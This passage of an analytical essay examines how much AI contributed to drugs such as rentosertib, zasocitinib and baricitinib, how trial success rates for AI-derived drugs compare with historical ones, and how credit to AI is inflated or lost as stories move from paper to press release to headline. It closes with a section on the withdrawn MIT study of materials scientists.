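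To find a target, the researchers used PandaOmics, a program that ranks genes. It combined data on patients' lung tissue with maps of how proteins interact and with text from publications, grant applications and trials. The researchers chose the settings, restricting the search to kinases (enzymes that switch other proteins on or off) and receptor kinases, and turning on filters for novelty and for whether a small molecule could block the target. TNIK ranked first among the top five candidates.

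*The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story* describes the novelty filter as favouring targets that were probably new and patentable. The software was therefore always going to return a little-studied target, so TNIK's novelty is not evidence of unusual insight. The software can be credited with estimating which of the little-studied kinases was most likely to matter.

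According to Ren and colleagues, nobody had previously studied TNIK as a target for treating this disease. A lead investigator has gone further and said that nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before, according to AIAIAI.FYI, but that is an overstatement. The paper cites earlier work connecting TNIK to several signalling pathways that drive fibrosis, including TGF-β, the best known. Other researchers had also made TNIK inhibitors and published structures of two of them attached to the protein.

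The molecule came from a second program, Chemistry42. The team chose a standard place to block a kinase like TNIK, the pocket where it binds ATP, the cell's fuel. The team then set the program to propose molecules that would bond with a particular point in the pocket and reach into a cavity behind it. That cavity varies more between kinases than the pocket does, so a drug that fills it is less likely to block other kinases.

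The first rounds produced strong TNIK inhibitors, but the leading compounds dissolved poorly and broke down too quickly in liver extracts. Further optimization reduced these problems enough to yield rentosertib. Ren and colleagues don't distinguish the chemists' changes from the software's in their account of this optimization, so the AI's contribution to the final molecule is uncertain.

There is also some doubt about whether the drug works through TNIK. It inhibited TNIK more strongly than any other kinase the team tested, but at higher concentrations it also blocked several others involved in fibrosis, including a TGF-β receptor. Any benefit to patients may therefore come partly from blocking targets fibrosis researchers already knew about. But silencing the TNIK gene in cultured lung cells reproduced some of the drug's effects, which supports the software's choice of target.

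The phase 2a trial included 71 patients in China. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes four arms of equal size: placebo, 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day and 60 mg once a day, each taken for 12 weeks alongside the patients' usual medicines. The trial mainly tested safety, but it also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that this capacity rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in those on placebo.

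The two groups therefore differed by about 119 mL. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* understates the improvement over placebo, giving it as 98.4 mL. For comparison, *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* puts the smallest change that matters to patients at about 80 mL.

That effect would be impressive if it held up, but each arm had only about 18 people. The trial's report in *Nature Medicine* (2025) gives a 95% confidence interval of 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the highest dose and −116.1 to 75.6 mL for placebo. Those figures imply a true gap anywhere from slightly below zero to about 250 mL, so the result justified a larger trial but little else.

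Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on September 9 that it had dosed the first patient in the larger trial, which it called "the World's First Phase III Trial of a Generative AI-Driven Innovative Drug". According to AIAIAI.FYI, about 320 patients at 47 centres in China will take rentosertib or a placebo for a year, and the main results are due around October 2029.

Whether rentosertib was first depends on the definition of "generative AI-driven". Generate Biomedicines, another company that designs drugs with AI, had already taken GB-0895 into phase 3, a stage that Patsnap Synapse notes Insilico had not yet reached. GB-0895 is an antibody that blocks TSLP, a known target in asthma, and AIAIAI.FYI quotes its maker as saying that it was "optimized using AI". Insilico's claim holds if the term excludes improving an antibody for a known target. A safer description of rentosertib is the first drug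 in phase 3 for which AI helped find both the target and the molecule.

### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib is closer to approval than rentosertib but has a weaker claim to being AI-discovered. It blocks TYK2, a protein involved in the immune attack on the skin in psoriasis. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it, and Takeda is now developing it. Nimbus assessed more than 13,000 compounds using physics-based simulations combined with machine learning. The simulations use the forces between atoms to estimate how tightly a molecule will bind, whereas a machine-learning model learns from examples of molecules that did or did not bind.

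People who define AI as machine learning can credit it with at most part of the search. Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, and Peter Tummino, its president of research and development, does not want to call it the "first AI-approved drug", according to AIAIAI.FYI. His reluctance is notable because the label usually brings a company attention.

The target, TYK2, was not new either, since an approved drug, deucravacitinib, already blocks it. But the computation may still have mattered a great deal to patients. In a head-to-head phase 3 trial, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib. In *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*, Stein Gold (2026), who led the trial, attributes the gap to how selectively the drugs block TYK2 and how long they suppress an inflammatory signal. Careful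 molecular design should improve selectivity. A count that includes only drugs with new targets would miss this kind of advance.

### Halicin and baricitinib

In 2020, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found halicin by using a neural network to rank existing molecules. They trained the network on about 2,300 compounds that they had tested against *E. coli*, then used it to score roughly 6,000 molecules that other scientists had developed as possible drugs. Of the 99 high-ranking molecules they tested, 51 stopped the bacteria from growing, compared with only 2 of the 63 with the lowest scores. The network had clearly learned something about which molecules work against *E. coli*, though comparison with the lowest-scoring molecules is an easy test.

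The researchers picked out halicin partly because it looked unlike existing antibiotics. Others had already studied the molecule as a treatment for diabetes, so the AI discovered a property of a known compound. Halicin worked against resistant infections in mice. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* treats such antibiotic work as a clearer demonstration of AI than an earlier, much-publicized drug design. Nearly seven years later, halicin does not appear to have entered a human trial. Antibiotics earn companies little money, which may explain the lack of a trial as much as any shortcoming of the molecule.

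Eli Lilly already sold baricitinib for rheumatoid arthritis when researchers at the London company BenevolentAI proposed it as a treatment for COVID-19 in *The Lancet* in February 2020. They had searched the company's database of biomedical relationships for approved drugs that might block a protein the virus could use to enter lung cells. Baricitinib stood out because it also reduces inflammation.

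Large randomized trials followed. In one with 1,033 patients, adding baricitinib to the antiviral remdesivir cut the median recovery time from eight days to seven. In Britain's RECOVERY trial, with 8,156 patients, 12% of those who received baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 14% of those who didn't. The FDA approved baricitinib for hospitalized adults with COVID-19 in May 2022.

Baricitinib's benefit probably comes mostly from calming inflammation, so the software may have picked the right drug largely for the wrong reason. Doctors were also trying other anti-inflammatory drugs in 2020 and might have reached this one without AI. Even so, BenevolentAI named it weeks before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, and the drug now has better evidence of saving lives than anything else people describe as AI-discovered. Trackers that report no approved AI drugs leave it out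 because the molecule was old. That definition is defensible, but readers who conclude from it that AI has not yet helped any patient give AI too little credit.

### DSP-1181, the first "first"

In January 2020 the British company Exscientia and its Japanese partner Sumitomo announced DSP-1181 as the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* describes it as a long-acting activator of a serotonin receptor, meant to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder. The receptor was already a familiar drug target, so any credit AI deserves is for designing the molecule.

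That announcement's claim to a first also depended on the word "designed". *Clinical potential of AI in drug discovery and development* (2024) reports that most of the AI-discovered molecules that reached trials before 2020 were old drugs with new uses. DSP-1181 was therefore a first only among AI drugs that were new molecules.

The drug's developers dropped it after phase 1. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, it had a favourable safety profile, and such decisions often depend on expected effectiveness, competition or business strategy. A drug can therefore do well on safety and still be counted as a failure, because the statistics usually count a phase as a success only when the drug moves on to the next one.

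### "Months instead of years"

Exscientia said the early research on DSP-1181 took less than 12 months, compared with an average of four and a half years. The best-known such figure is Insilico's 18 months for rentosertib. It covers the time from the discovery of the target to the choice of a preclinical candidate, the molecule a company decides to prepare for human trials. It excludes the later safety studies that regulators require and all human trials.

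Estimates of how long the same work ordinarily takes vary. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* compares Insilico's 18 months with four to five years, *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* with three to five, and BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* with two and a half to four. The saving could therefore be anywhere from one year to three and a half years. *AI in Drug Discovery* gives three to six years, but for the period from target to phase 1, which is longer than the one Insilico timed.

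None of these averages comes from a matched comparison. A project on a kinase with a published structure should go faster than one on a protein that nobody has managed to block, with or without AI. The averages also depend on when timing starts. In an earlier project, Insilico said it had designed and tested a set of molecules against the kinase DDR1 within 46 days. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* relays the criticism that this figure excluded the time spent developing the model and that the work relied on a good deal of existing knowledge about which shapes fit the target.

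*Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* repeats an estimate of $150,000 in out-of-pocket costs for the 18 months of work on rentosertib, but warns that both numbers came from the industry. The paper on rentosertib has 30 authors, so the $150,000 can hardly include their salaries.

Delphi Digital's *The AI-designed drug pipeline* reports that more than 20 Insilico programmes from 2021 to 2024 took 12 to 18 months to reach a preclinical candidate. Luck is unlikely to explain such consistent speed, but the figures would be more informative if they also covered programmes that never produced a candidate.

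Even if AI did save three years of early research on rentosertib, that would shorten the drug's total development time by only about a quarter. Rentosertib entered phase 1 in 2021, so its trials will have taken about eight years by the time the phase 3 results arrive. Adding one and a half years of early research brings the total to about nine and a half years, compared with about twelve and a half if early research had taken four and a half. "Months instead of years" suggests a much larger saving to readers who don't know which stage it describes.

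### Success rates in trials

The usual figures on trial success come from Jayatunga and colleagues' 2024 analysis of drugs from AI-native companies through 2023. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that 21 of the 24 molecules that had completed phase 1 succeeded. Jayatunga and colleagues give this as a rate of 80 to 90%, compared with a historical range of 40 to 65%. In phase 2 the rate was about 40%, based on only ten molecules.

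Chance is a poor explanation for the phase 1 result. If the true rate had been 65%, the top of the historical range, 24 molecules would have produced at least 21 successes only about 1% of the time. The phase 2 success rate of 40% is much less informative. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* calls it consistent with historical averages, while the data company PitchBook, cited by BioSpace, compares it with an industry average of 29% and concludes that AI drugs do better. But ten drugs with a 29% chance each would produce four or more successes about a third of the time.

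Newer figures also favour AI in phase 1, though the success rate is a little lower than in earlier figures. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies had a 75% success rate in phase 1 over the latest three years. IQVIA, a health data company, compared them with other programmes at companies of the same size. This removes one possible bias, because a small company with a single promising drug has more reason to push it into phase 2 than a large one with fifty. Roland calls the advantage substantial but does not give the rate for the other programmes. In phase 2 the two groups did about equally well, and too few drugs had finished phase 3 to analyse.

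Phase 2 remains uncertain because few of the drugs have completed it. Of the 117 drugs Haque and Sai-Palm counted, 60 had completed phase 1 but only 8 had completed phase 2. These figures cover all completed trials, whether or not they succeeded.

Some of the field's best-known companies have had phase 2 failures. Recursion's drug for a condition of the brain's blood vessels proved safe but showed little evidence of working, according to Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025). *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that BenevolentAI, which had suggested baricitinib, cut 30% of its staff after its lead drug disappointed. Verge Genomics' treatment for the nerve disease ALS never got beyond an early-stage trial, according to Bilodeau's *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (2026).

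### Easier targets could produce the same numbers

Software that predicts how people will tolerate, absorb and clear a drug could well improve its odds in phase 1. A company can also improve those odds by choosing targets that earlier drugs have shown to be safe to block.

Suppose 90% of drugs against familiar targets and 50% of drugs against new targets pass phase 1, whoever designs them. A company that splits its programmes equally between the two will have a 70% success rate. A company with nine-tenths of its programmes on familiar targets will have an 86% success rate, even if its software does nothing to improve its drugs.

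Some evidence suggests that this is happening. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues, who argue that most AI programmes work on established biology, with chemistry that is less likely to cause safety problems. IQVIA's data also show that the largest share of programmes used AI to design a molecule, typically for a known target. IQVIA matched companies by size but does not report matching their drugs by target, so its 75% figure has the same weakness.

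Repurposed drugs could inflate the phase 1 rate further, because many have already passed a safety trial for another disease. If 8 of the 24 molecules in the 2024 analysis were repurposed and all 8 passed, the success rate for the other 16 would still be 81%. That is well above the historical range, so repurposing alone probably doesn't explain the advantage.

Easier targets don't fully explain AI drugs' trial results either. If earlier drugs had shown that blocking a target helps patients, new drugs against it should also do better in phase 2, but AI drugs have so far been about average there. The explanation works best for targets that are known to be safe but not known to matter in the disease. Roland fairly points out, in AI's favour, that if AI merely rushed weak drugs through phase 1, those drugs should fail in phase 2 more often than other companies' drugs. To tell whether better molecules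 or easier targets explain the results, researchers would need to compare AI drugs with others that act on the same target and entered trials at about the same time.

### No new molecule approved yet

By late November 2026, neither the FDA nor its European counterpart had approved a new molecule that trackers count as AI-discovered.

Delphi Digital, which writes for investors, argues that early savings are valuable by themselves, because AI companies can succeed without improving the odds in trials if AI makes each attempt cheaper and faster. A company that can afford twice as many attempts should eventually have more successes, but someone also has to pay for the trials, where most of the time and money goes. The chemist Peter Coveney, in Scientific Computing World's *Why AI drug revolution hasn't delivered*, argues that early research was never the main obstacle. Roland's figures fit that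 view, because development across the whole industry took as long in 2025 as at any time in the past decade. According to ProMarket, BCG itself concludes that the net effect of AI is positive but modest.

The other reply is that it is too early to expect an approval. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an estimate that the three phases of trials for a cancer drug take 10.8 years on average. The first AI-designed molecule entered trials in 2020, so at that pace an approval around 2031 would be normal. The lack of approvals by December 2026 is therefore weak evidence against AI. A drug's fast start also gives little reason to think it will work.

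According to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026), the FDA is expected to decide on zasocitinib in mid-March 2027. If the drug is approved, it could be called the first AI-derived new drug under BCG's definition. *Number of Diseases Cured by AI* would still show zero, because the drug's target was already known and it controls psoriasis without curing it.

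## How credit to AI grows as a story spreads

If the FDA approves zasocitinib, most people will hear about it from a headline, which has no room to explain what the software did. Stories about AI discoveries usually start with a paper, followed by a company post or press release, then headlines, executives' reposts, articles based on other articles and sometimes a correction. Each writer has to shorten the story, and qualifiers are the easiest words to cut because a sentence still makes sense without them.

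### What drops out at each stage

The paper usually contains the qualifiers that matter most, for example that the researchers tested a drug only in cells or that it was one of several candidates. Authors may leave these out of the abstract, which is all that many people read. A bolder abstract might help them get published and funded.

A company's post tends to make the human share of the work look smaller. Anthropic's announcement of ART, for example, made its scientists' part sound smaller than the technical report did. This benefits a company that sells the model. Universities and funders have the opposite incentive, so AI can also lose credit at this stage. Bioplatforms Australia credited the analysis of Rosie's mutations to a sequencing centre that it helps to fund.

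Headline writers cut "helped", "may" and "potential" to save space and attract readers.

An executive who reposts the news brings it a large audience and may also change the wording. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI changed the description of ten Erdős problems from "listed as open" to "previously unsolved". Impressive results help a company attract customers, investors and staff.

Later articles often draw on earlier ones instead of the paper. This mainly saves the writers time, since reading a technical paper can take hours. But details that the first reporters considered minor then disappear, such as the experts' role in picking the drug from the AI's list.

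A correction comes last, if at all, and the people who spread the original story have little to gain from publicizing it.

Many outlets work directly from the company's post, so the stages don't form a strict chain. If the post omits a qualifier, nearly every story will lack it, whereas a headline writer's omission misleads only that outlet's readers and anyone who copies the headline.

### C2S-Scale and the cold tumours

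On October 15, 2025, Google announced that an AI model it built with Yale University had helped find a possible new approach to treating cancer. The model, C2S-Scale, is a language model trained on data from more than 50 million cells. Its developers turn each cell into a "sentence" of gene names, ordered from most to least active.

The approach is aimed at "cold" tumours, which the immune system does not detect. Cells display fragments of their proteins on their surface, a process called antigen presentation, and T cells check the fragments for signs of disease. Interferon, a signalling protein, makes cells display more fragments. The researchers wanted a drug that would strengthen this effect where a little interferon was already present, but do nothing elsewhere.

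Researchers used the model to simulate the effects of more than 4,000 drugs in patient samples, where tumour and immune cells still interacted and some interferon was present, and in isolated cell lines without immune cells. They then looked for drugs that the model predicted would increase antigen presentation only in the patient samples.

The model's prediction for silmitasertib, an existing experimental cancer drug that blocks the enzyme CK2, fitted this pattern well. The team tested the prediction in human neuroendocrine cells, which were absent from the model's training data. Azizi and Perozzi (2025), in *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway*, report that the drug alone had no effect on antigen presentation, a low dose of interferon had a modest effect, and the two together increased it by roughly 50%. *Cell2Sentence-Scale 27B*, a summary of the research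 paper, mentions tests in two human cell models.

Azizi and Perozzi, who both work for Google, do not say what the 50% is measured against. If it was measured against untreated cells, and interferon alone had added 30%, then the drug raised the result only about 15% above the level reached with interferon alone. They also do not say how many candidates the laboratory tested, so the model's hit rate is unknown.

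Still, the result seems to be new. Researchers already knew that CK2 influences the immune system, but according to Azizi and Perozzi, nobody had reported that blocking it with silmitasertib increases antigen presentation. People chose the question, the two settings and the pattern to look for, and the model supplied the prediction that led them to this drug. The prediction was a substantial contribution, though it is unclear whether they needed this model to get it. Anonymous commenters on Hacker News soon objected that the researchers had not tried other models on the same task, and that simple linear models sometimes do as well as large ones at predicting how cells respond. They were right that a comparison was missing, but that doesn't show that a simpler model would have picked silmitasertib.

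### What Google and its chief executive wrote

*Scaling Large Language Models for Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis* appeared as a preprint, a paper posted before journal review. An earlier abstract does not mention the drug silmitasertib, which appears in the October version (Rizvi, Levine and colleagues, 2025). Neither abstract contains the word "cancer", which Google put in the title of its post.

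That title qualifies the claim with "helped" and "potential". The post's second paragraph is less careful, stating that "this discovery reveals a promising new pathway" for developing cancer therapies. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then put it more cautiously. Gupta (2025), in *Sundar Pichai hails 'exciting milestone' as Google AI generates novel hypothesis*, quotes him as writing that the discovery "may reveal" such a pathway "with more preclinical and clinical tests". His repost quickly drew millions of views, so in this case it spread a more accurate version than the company's own text.

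| | Preprint abstract | Google's post | Pichai's post | Boldest coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's part | Its predictions "enabled" a screen | "Helped discover"; "generated a novel hypothesis" | "Generated a novel hypothesis" | "Has discovered" |
| The finding | A drug with "potential" to amplify antigen presentation | A "potential cancer therapy pathway" | A pathway that further tests "may reveal" | A "cancer treatment method" |
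| The test | Human cell models | Living cells | Living cells | "Clinical validation" |

### What the headlines added

Outlets dropped different qualifiers in their headlines. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's new Gemma model helped discover a new cancer treatment pathway* kept "helped" but omitted "potential". BGR's *An Open Google AI Model May Have Helped Discover A New Therapy* was even more cautious than Google about the AI's role, but called the pathway a therapy. PC Gamer's *A Google AI model has discovered a promising new cancer treatment method* gave the AI full credit for discovering a treatment, although the article itself describes the cell experiments quite accurately.

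Some coverage added claims that Google had not made. TechRadar's *This potential Google AI cancer treatment breakthrough could be AI's moonshot moment* suggests in its subheading that the model may have done "what cancer researchers could not". It says no human researcher had been able to make cold cancer cells visible. But Azizi and Perozzi report that between 10% and 30% of the model's hits were drugs already known from the literature, so people had already found some of the answers. TechRadar also describes the task as creating a drug, when it was to choose an existing one.

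Google wrote that the treatment would make a tumour more visible to the immune system. TechRadar took this to mean that doctors could diagnose cancer much earlier, and the headline of MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google‑Yale Gemma AI Flags Drug Pairing That Could Aid Cancer Detection* gives the same impression. The experiment had nothing to do with diagnosis, and a tumour is no easier to see on a scan when a T cell recognizes a fragment on it.

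Gadget Review's *Google's AI Might Have Found a Way to Make Cancer Visible* calls the evidence "clinical validation", which would mean tests in patients. William Haseltine's *How A New AI Model Exposes A Hidden Weakness In Cancer Cells* credits the model with identifying a mechanism that lets some tumours evade the immune system. But the experiment showed what a drug does to cells, and the Yale researchers were still investigating why.

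Pichai called the work an "exciting milestone", but Somatirtha later reported, in *C2S-Scale 27B AI Model Decodes Cellular Language, Predicts Cancer Therapy Pathways*, that he had called it a "monumental breakthrough". A reader who knew only the later article would wrongly blame Pichai for the exaggeration.

Google supplied the words "discovery", "promising" and "milestone", so it deserves some blame for the excited tone. But the worst factual errors, about diagnosis and clinical tests, came from outlets that could have avoided them by reading the post more carefully.

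### How often press releases exaggerate

These examples can't show how common such changes are, because bad headlines are easy to find. The best-known systematic study covers health research in general and predates the current wave of AI stories. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the papers they described and the 668 news stories that resulted. It counted a release or story as exaggerated if its wording was stronger than the paper's.

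The researchers looked for three kinds of exaggeration: advice to readers, causal claims based on correlations, and conclusions about humans from research on animals, cells or simulations. Each kind appeared in 33% to 40% of the relevant press releases.

The conclusions about humans are the closest match to C2S-Scale. When a press release exaggerated these conclusions, 86% of the news stories did too, compared with about 10% when the release did not. A story was therefore about nine times as likely to exaggerate if the release had. Sumner and colleagues report an odds ratio of 56, which compares the odds (the chance of exaggerating divided by the chance of not doing so) rather than the chances themselves. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on 48 press releases, and the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 211.

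This suggests that journalists add less exaggeration than critics assume. It doesn't prove that press releases cause the rest, since an exciting paper could lead both the press officer and the reporter to exaggerate. But press releases are journalists' main source for such news, and scientists normally approve them. In a preliminary survey by the same team, a surprising number of scientists admitted that their own releases claimed more than the science justified.

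The team repeated the study with press releases from 2014 and 2015. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) again found a strong link for causal claims and for conclusions about humans. The link for advice disappeared, perhaps because the method also counted sensible additions as exaggeration, such as a warning not to eat too much chocolate. Journal press releases followed the same general pattern as university ones. *Causal interpretation of correlational studies*, an analysis of German medical news, gives the exaggeration rates in journal releases as 23% for advice and 21% for causal claims.

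### Whether exaggeration pays

Press officers presumably exaggerate because they expect more coverage. In the original study, half of the releases that exaggerated a finding's relevance to humans got into the news, compared with 43% of those that did not. That difference could be due to chance, and the repeat study also found no clear advantage. But Bratton and colleagues cite a Dutch study of 129 press releases in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to get news coverage. Exaggeration may therefore increase coverage, but the evidence is mixed.

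A randomized trial offers better evidence. For *Claims of causality in health news*, by Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), nine British press offices sent the researchers 312 press releases before publication. For each release, the researchers randomly chose whether to propose wording that matched the evidence, a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect, both changes, or, as a control, only a harmless synonym. The press offices could refuse the changes. The researchers then analysed 2,257 resulting news items without knowing which changes they had proposed for each release.

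Matching the wording to the evidence did not reduce coverage, since 55% of the releases made the news with or without the proposed changes. But it had only a small effect on accuracy. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases when the researchers had proposed better wording and in 52% when they had not. One reason is that most press releases in the control group already matched the evidence. Comparing the releases as published gives a much larger gap, 60% against 32%, but that comparison is not randomized, and press offices that choose careful wording may differ in other ways.

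The added sentences measure more directly how qualifiers disappear. When a published release explained whether the study could show cause and effect, only 20% of the news items did so too. When the release had no such explanation, reporters almost never supplied one.

In the trial, Adams and colleagues proposed words such as "may" for correlations but allowed direct causal claims for experiments. The same principle would help AI get the credit it has earned. For example, if the Lean community had certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a headline that still called the proof "claimed" would be unnecessarily cautious.

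Press offices can also change their habits. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (2020), Bratton, Adams and colleagues, from the same research group, reported that overstated causal claims in press releases had become less common after the 2014 study. This was not a randomized experiment, so other pressures on universities may explain part of the fall.

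### Evidence about AI in particular

None of those studies measured whether a story gave AI too much credit. Research on AI itself has mostly covered the first stage, the scientific paper. *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology* reviewed 62 studies from 2019 that used machine learning to predict how cancer patients would fare. It looked for "spin", wording that makes results seem better than they are, and found overly strong or leading words in 35 of them.

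The reviewers had to adapt their checklist from other kinds of medical research, and they describe suspicious wording instead of giving a verdict on each paper. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature*, a review of 35 earlier reports, found spin throughout medicine, most often in clinical trials, so AI papers may be no worse than others. But they can already overstate their findings before anyone else reports on them. The studies of press releases would not detect this, because they measure accuracy against the paper.

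News about AI may differ from health news mainly in its sources. J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen analysed 760 articles from six British outlets in *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018). Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, announcements or initiatives, and a third of the sources came from industry. The study was done well before ChatGPT, so the shares may have changed. If companies still set much of the agenda, their posts have the same role as university press releases in health news, except that companies also have a product to sell.

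### Why people can also give AI too little credit

Headlines that overstate AI's role might suggest that people are eager to credit machines. Experiments paint a more complicated picture.

*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), by Ziv Epstein and colleagues, examined how descriptions of an AI affect who gets credit for an artwork. People who saw the AI as more humanlike also held it more responsible for the work. Describing the AI as an agent that planned and created, instead of as an artist's tool, shifted these views and led people to give the artist less of the credit. Although the study was about art, "Claude discovered" and "researchers using Claude discovered" could plausibly differ in the same way.

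In *Generative AI Entails a Credit–Blame Asymmetry* (2023), Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues make the ethical argument that someone who publishes a harmful text written with AI deserves full blame for carelessness, but someone who publishes a good one deserves less credit than if they had written it unaided, because it took less skill and effort. Several of them later tested the judgments of 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore for *Credit and Blame for AI-Generated Content* (2024). Participants generally gave a user more credit for a beneficial text if the model had been trained on that user's earlier writing. This training made little difference to blame for harmful texts, except to some extent in China.

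When a user loses credit, the AI does not necessarily gain it. In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (2025), Jessica He, Stephanie Houde and Justin Weisz asked 155 knowledge workers to judge contributions to a piece of writing. The workers consistently gave an AI partner less credit than a human partner for an equivalent contribution. The study covered writing in an office setting, and biologists or mathematicians might judge a discovery differently.

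This is compatible with inflated headlines, because the participants knew what each partner had contributed. Someone who reads "AI discovers cancer treatment" does not know about the researchers who designed the screen, so they can credit only the AI.

Suppose an AI did a fifth of the important work on a drug, and readers give AI half the credit they would give a human. If a headline implies that the AI did everything, they will give it 50% of the credit, which is far too much. If another AI did four-fifths of the work on a different project and the report is accurate, the same readers will give it 40%, which is far too little.

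The surveyed workers may also have judged how much praise an AI deserves rather than how much it contributed. A headline about a discovery is a claim about what the AI did, so a reader could believe it and still give the AI little credit in such a survey.

### How far corrections travel

The most relevant measurements come from outside AI. *The Spread of True and False News Online* (2018), by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral, examined about 126,000 stories that fact-checkers had rated and about three million people had shared on Twitter. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. This suggests that accuracy alone does not make a story spread, though it does not directly measure how corrections spread, since most of the true stories were not corrections.

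In *Dynamics of Cross-Platform Attention to Retracted Papers* (2022), Hao Peng, Daniel Romero and Emőke-Ágnes Horvát found that papers which journals later retracted had received more attention than comparable papers, including in the news. Most of this attention was over by the time of the retraction, so even a clear retraction can do little to limit the spread.

Some corrections about AI do get noticed. Weil's post about the Erdős problems led to critical news coverage within days, probably because a well-known company had made an embarrassing mistake that a named expert could refute in a sentence. By contrast, Google had little to retract about C2S-Scale, and its own later summary was looser than the original, changing a "hypothesis about cancer cellular behavior" to "a novel hypothesis for cancer therapy". PC Gamer could have corrected its headline by explaining that the drug had worked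 only in cells, but anyone who read the article already knew that.

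## What misplaced credit does to forecasts of AI capability

A headline that gives AI too much credit for a discovery also changes what readers expect AI to do next. Readers who believe a chatbot cured a dog may expect AI to cure people within a few years, while those who dismiss the story as hype may expect nothing from AI. How much a success story should change a forecast depends mainly on how likely the story was to appear even if AI contributed little, since experts who use AI can also succeed through their own skill.

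### What one story is worth

Suppose a reader wants to know whether AI can do a certain kind of research unaided, and puts the chance at 0.2 before hearing of any success. If AI can do it, a success story will appear with probability 0.9. If it can't, a story may still appear, because experts succeed with AI's help and headlines often leave the experts out. Suppose that probability is 0.6. Bayes' rule, which updates the chance of a hypothesis in light of new evidence, then gives

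(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 0.27.

The story should raise the reader's estimate from 20% to 27%. A reader who forgets about the experts might set the second probability at 0.05 instead of 0.6 and end up at 0.18 / 0.22, or about 82%.

Odds are often easier to work with. Each reader starts at odds of 1 to 4 and, after reading the story, multiplies them by the ratio of the two probabilities, which is 1.5 for the first reader and 18 for the second.

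Working in odds also makes double counting easy to see. If the first reader comes across five articles about the same discovery and counts each as new evidence, the reader multiplies the odds by 1.5 five times, which raises the estimate to about 66%. But if the last four articles only repeat the first, they would have appeared whether or not AI had the ability, and the estimate should stay at 27%. Five separate discoveries could justify 66%, provided nobody had picked them out from among many failures.

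Readers can also give an AI too little credit. When good records show that an AI worked alone, 0.05 is a reasonable value for the second probability, and the estimate should rise to 82%. A reader who assumes that an expert must have done the hard part will raise it only to 27%.

Some forecasters avoid this problem by specifying in the question what humans and AI may each contribute. State of AI Report's *Can AI Agents Make Scientific Discoveries?* explains a 2025 prediction that an AI agent would make a meaningful discovery from hypothesis to paper. A human may choose the broad field and provide access to a laboratory, but "cannot quietly supply the central idea". The same forecasters were wrong in 2023 about self-improving agents, but right in 2024 that an AI-generated paper would get into a major conference or workshop. Claude's search for ART, the enzyme system, might satisfy the strict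 wording of the 2025 prediction, but this is arguable because people directed the analysis that followed.

### A withdrawn study of materials scientists

In late 2024 a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released a paper that seemed to provide a comparison group, which most success stories lack. MIT has since disowned the paper, so its numbers are not evidence about AI, but the episode shows how a bad result can get into forecasts.

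Toner-Rodgers (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, described a large American company that gave an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in three waves, in random order. The tool supposedly led them to discover 44% more materials, file 39% more patents and build 17% more product prototypes. Toner-Rodgers also suggested that economic analyses that left out AI's effects on science might be incomplete. One such analysis was by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected significant effects to be more than a decade away.

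According to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, The Economist, The Wall Street Journal, the European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress cited the paper, and two leading MIT economists praised it. The Decoder reports that Nature also covered it. A reader could have seen the 44% figure in a newspaper, a central bank's publication and a briefing for Congress, and reasonably felt that evidence was accumulating, although all of it came from one dataset.

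On May 16, 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked the preprint server to withdraw the paper, but said that privacy rules prevented it from disclosing the outcome of its review. Acemoglu and his colleague David Autor, both thanked in the paper, said they were speaking out because the paper was already affecting "discussions and projections about the effects of AI on science".

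It is unclear how much the paper changed any particular forecast. Anyone who raised an estimate because of it should return to the earlier estimate but not go below it, since untrustworthy data don't show that AI fails to help materials scientists. This is hard to do because few people remember which article changed their mind.

### Forecasts of the Riemann hypothesis

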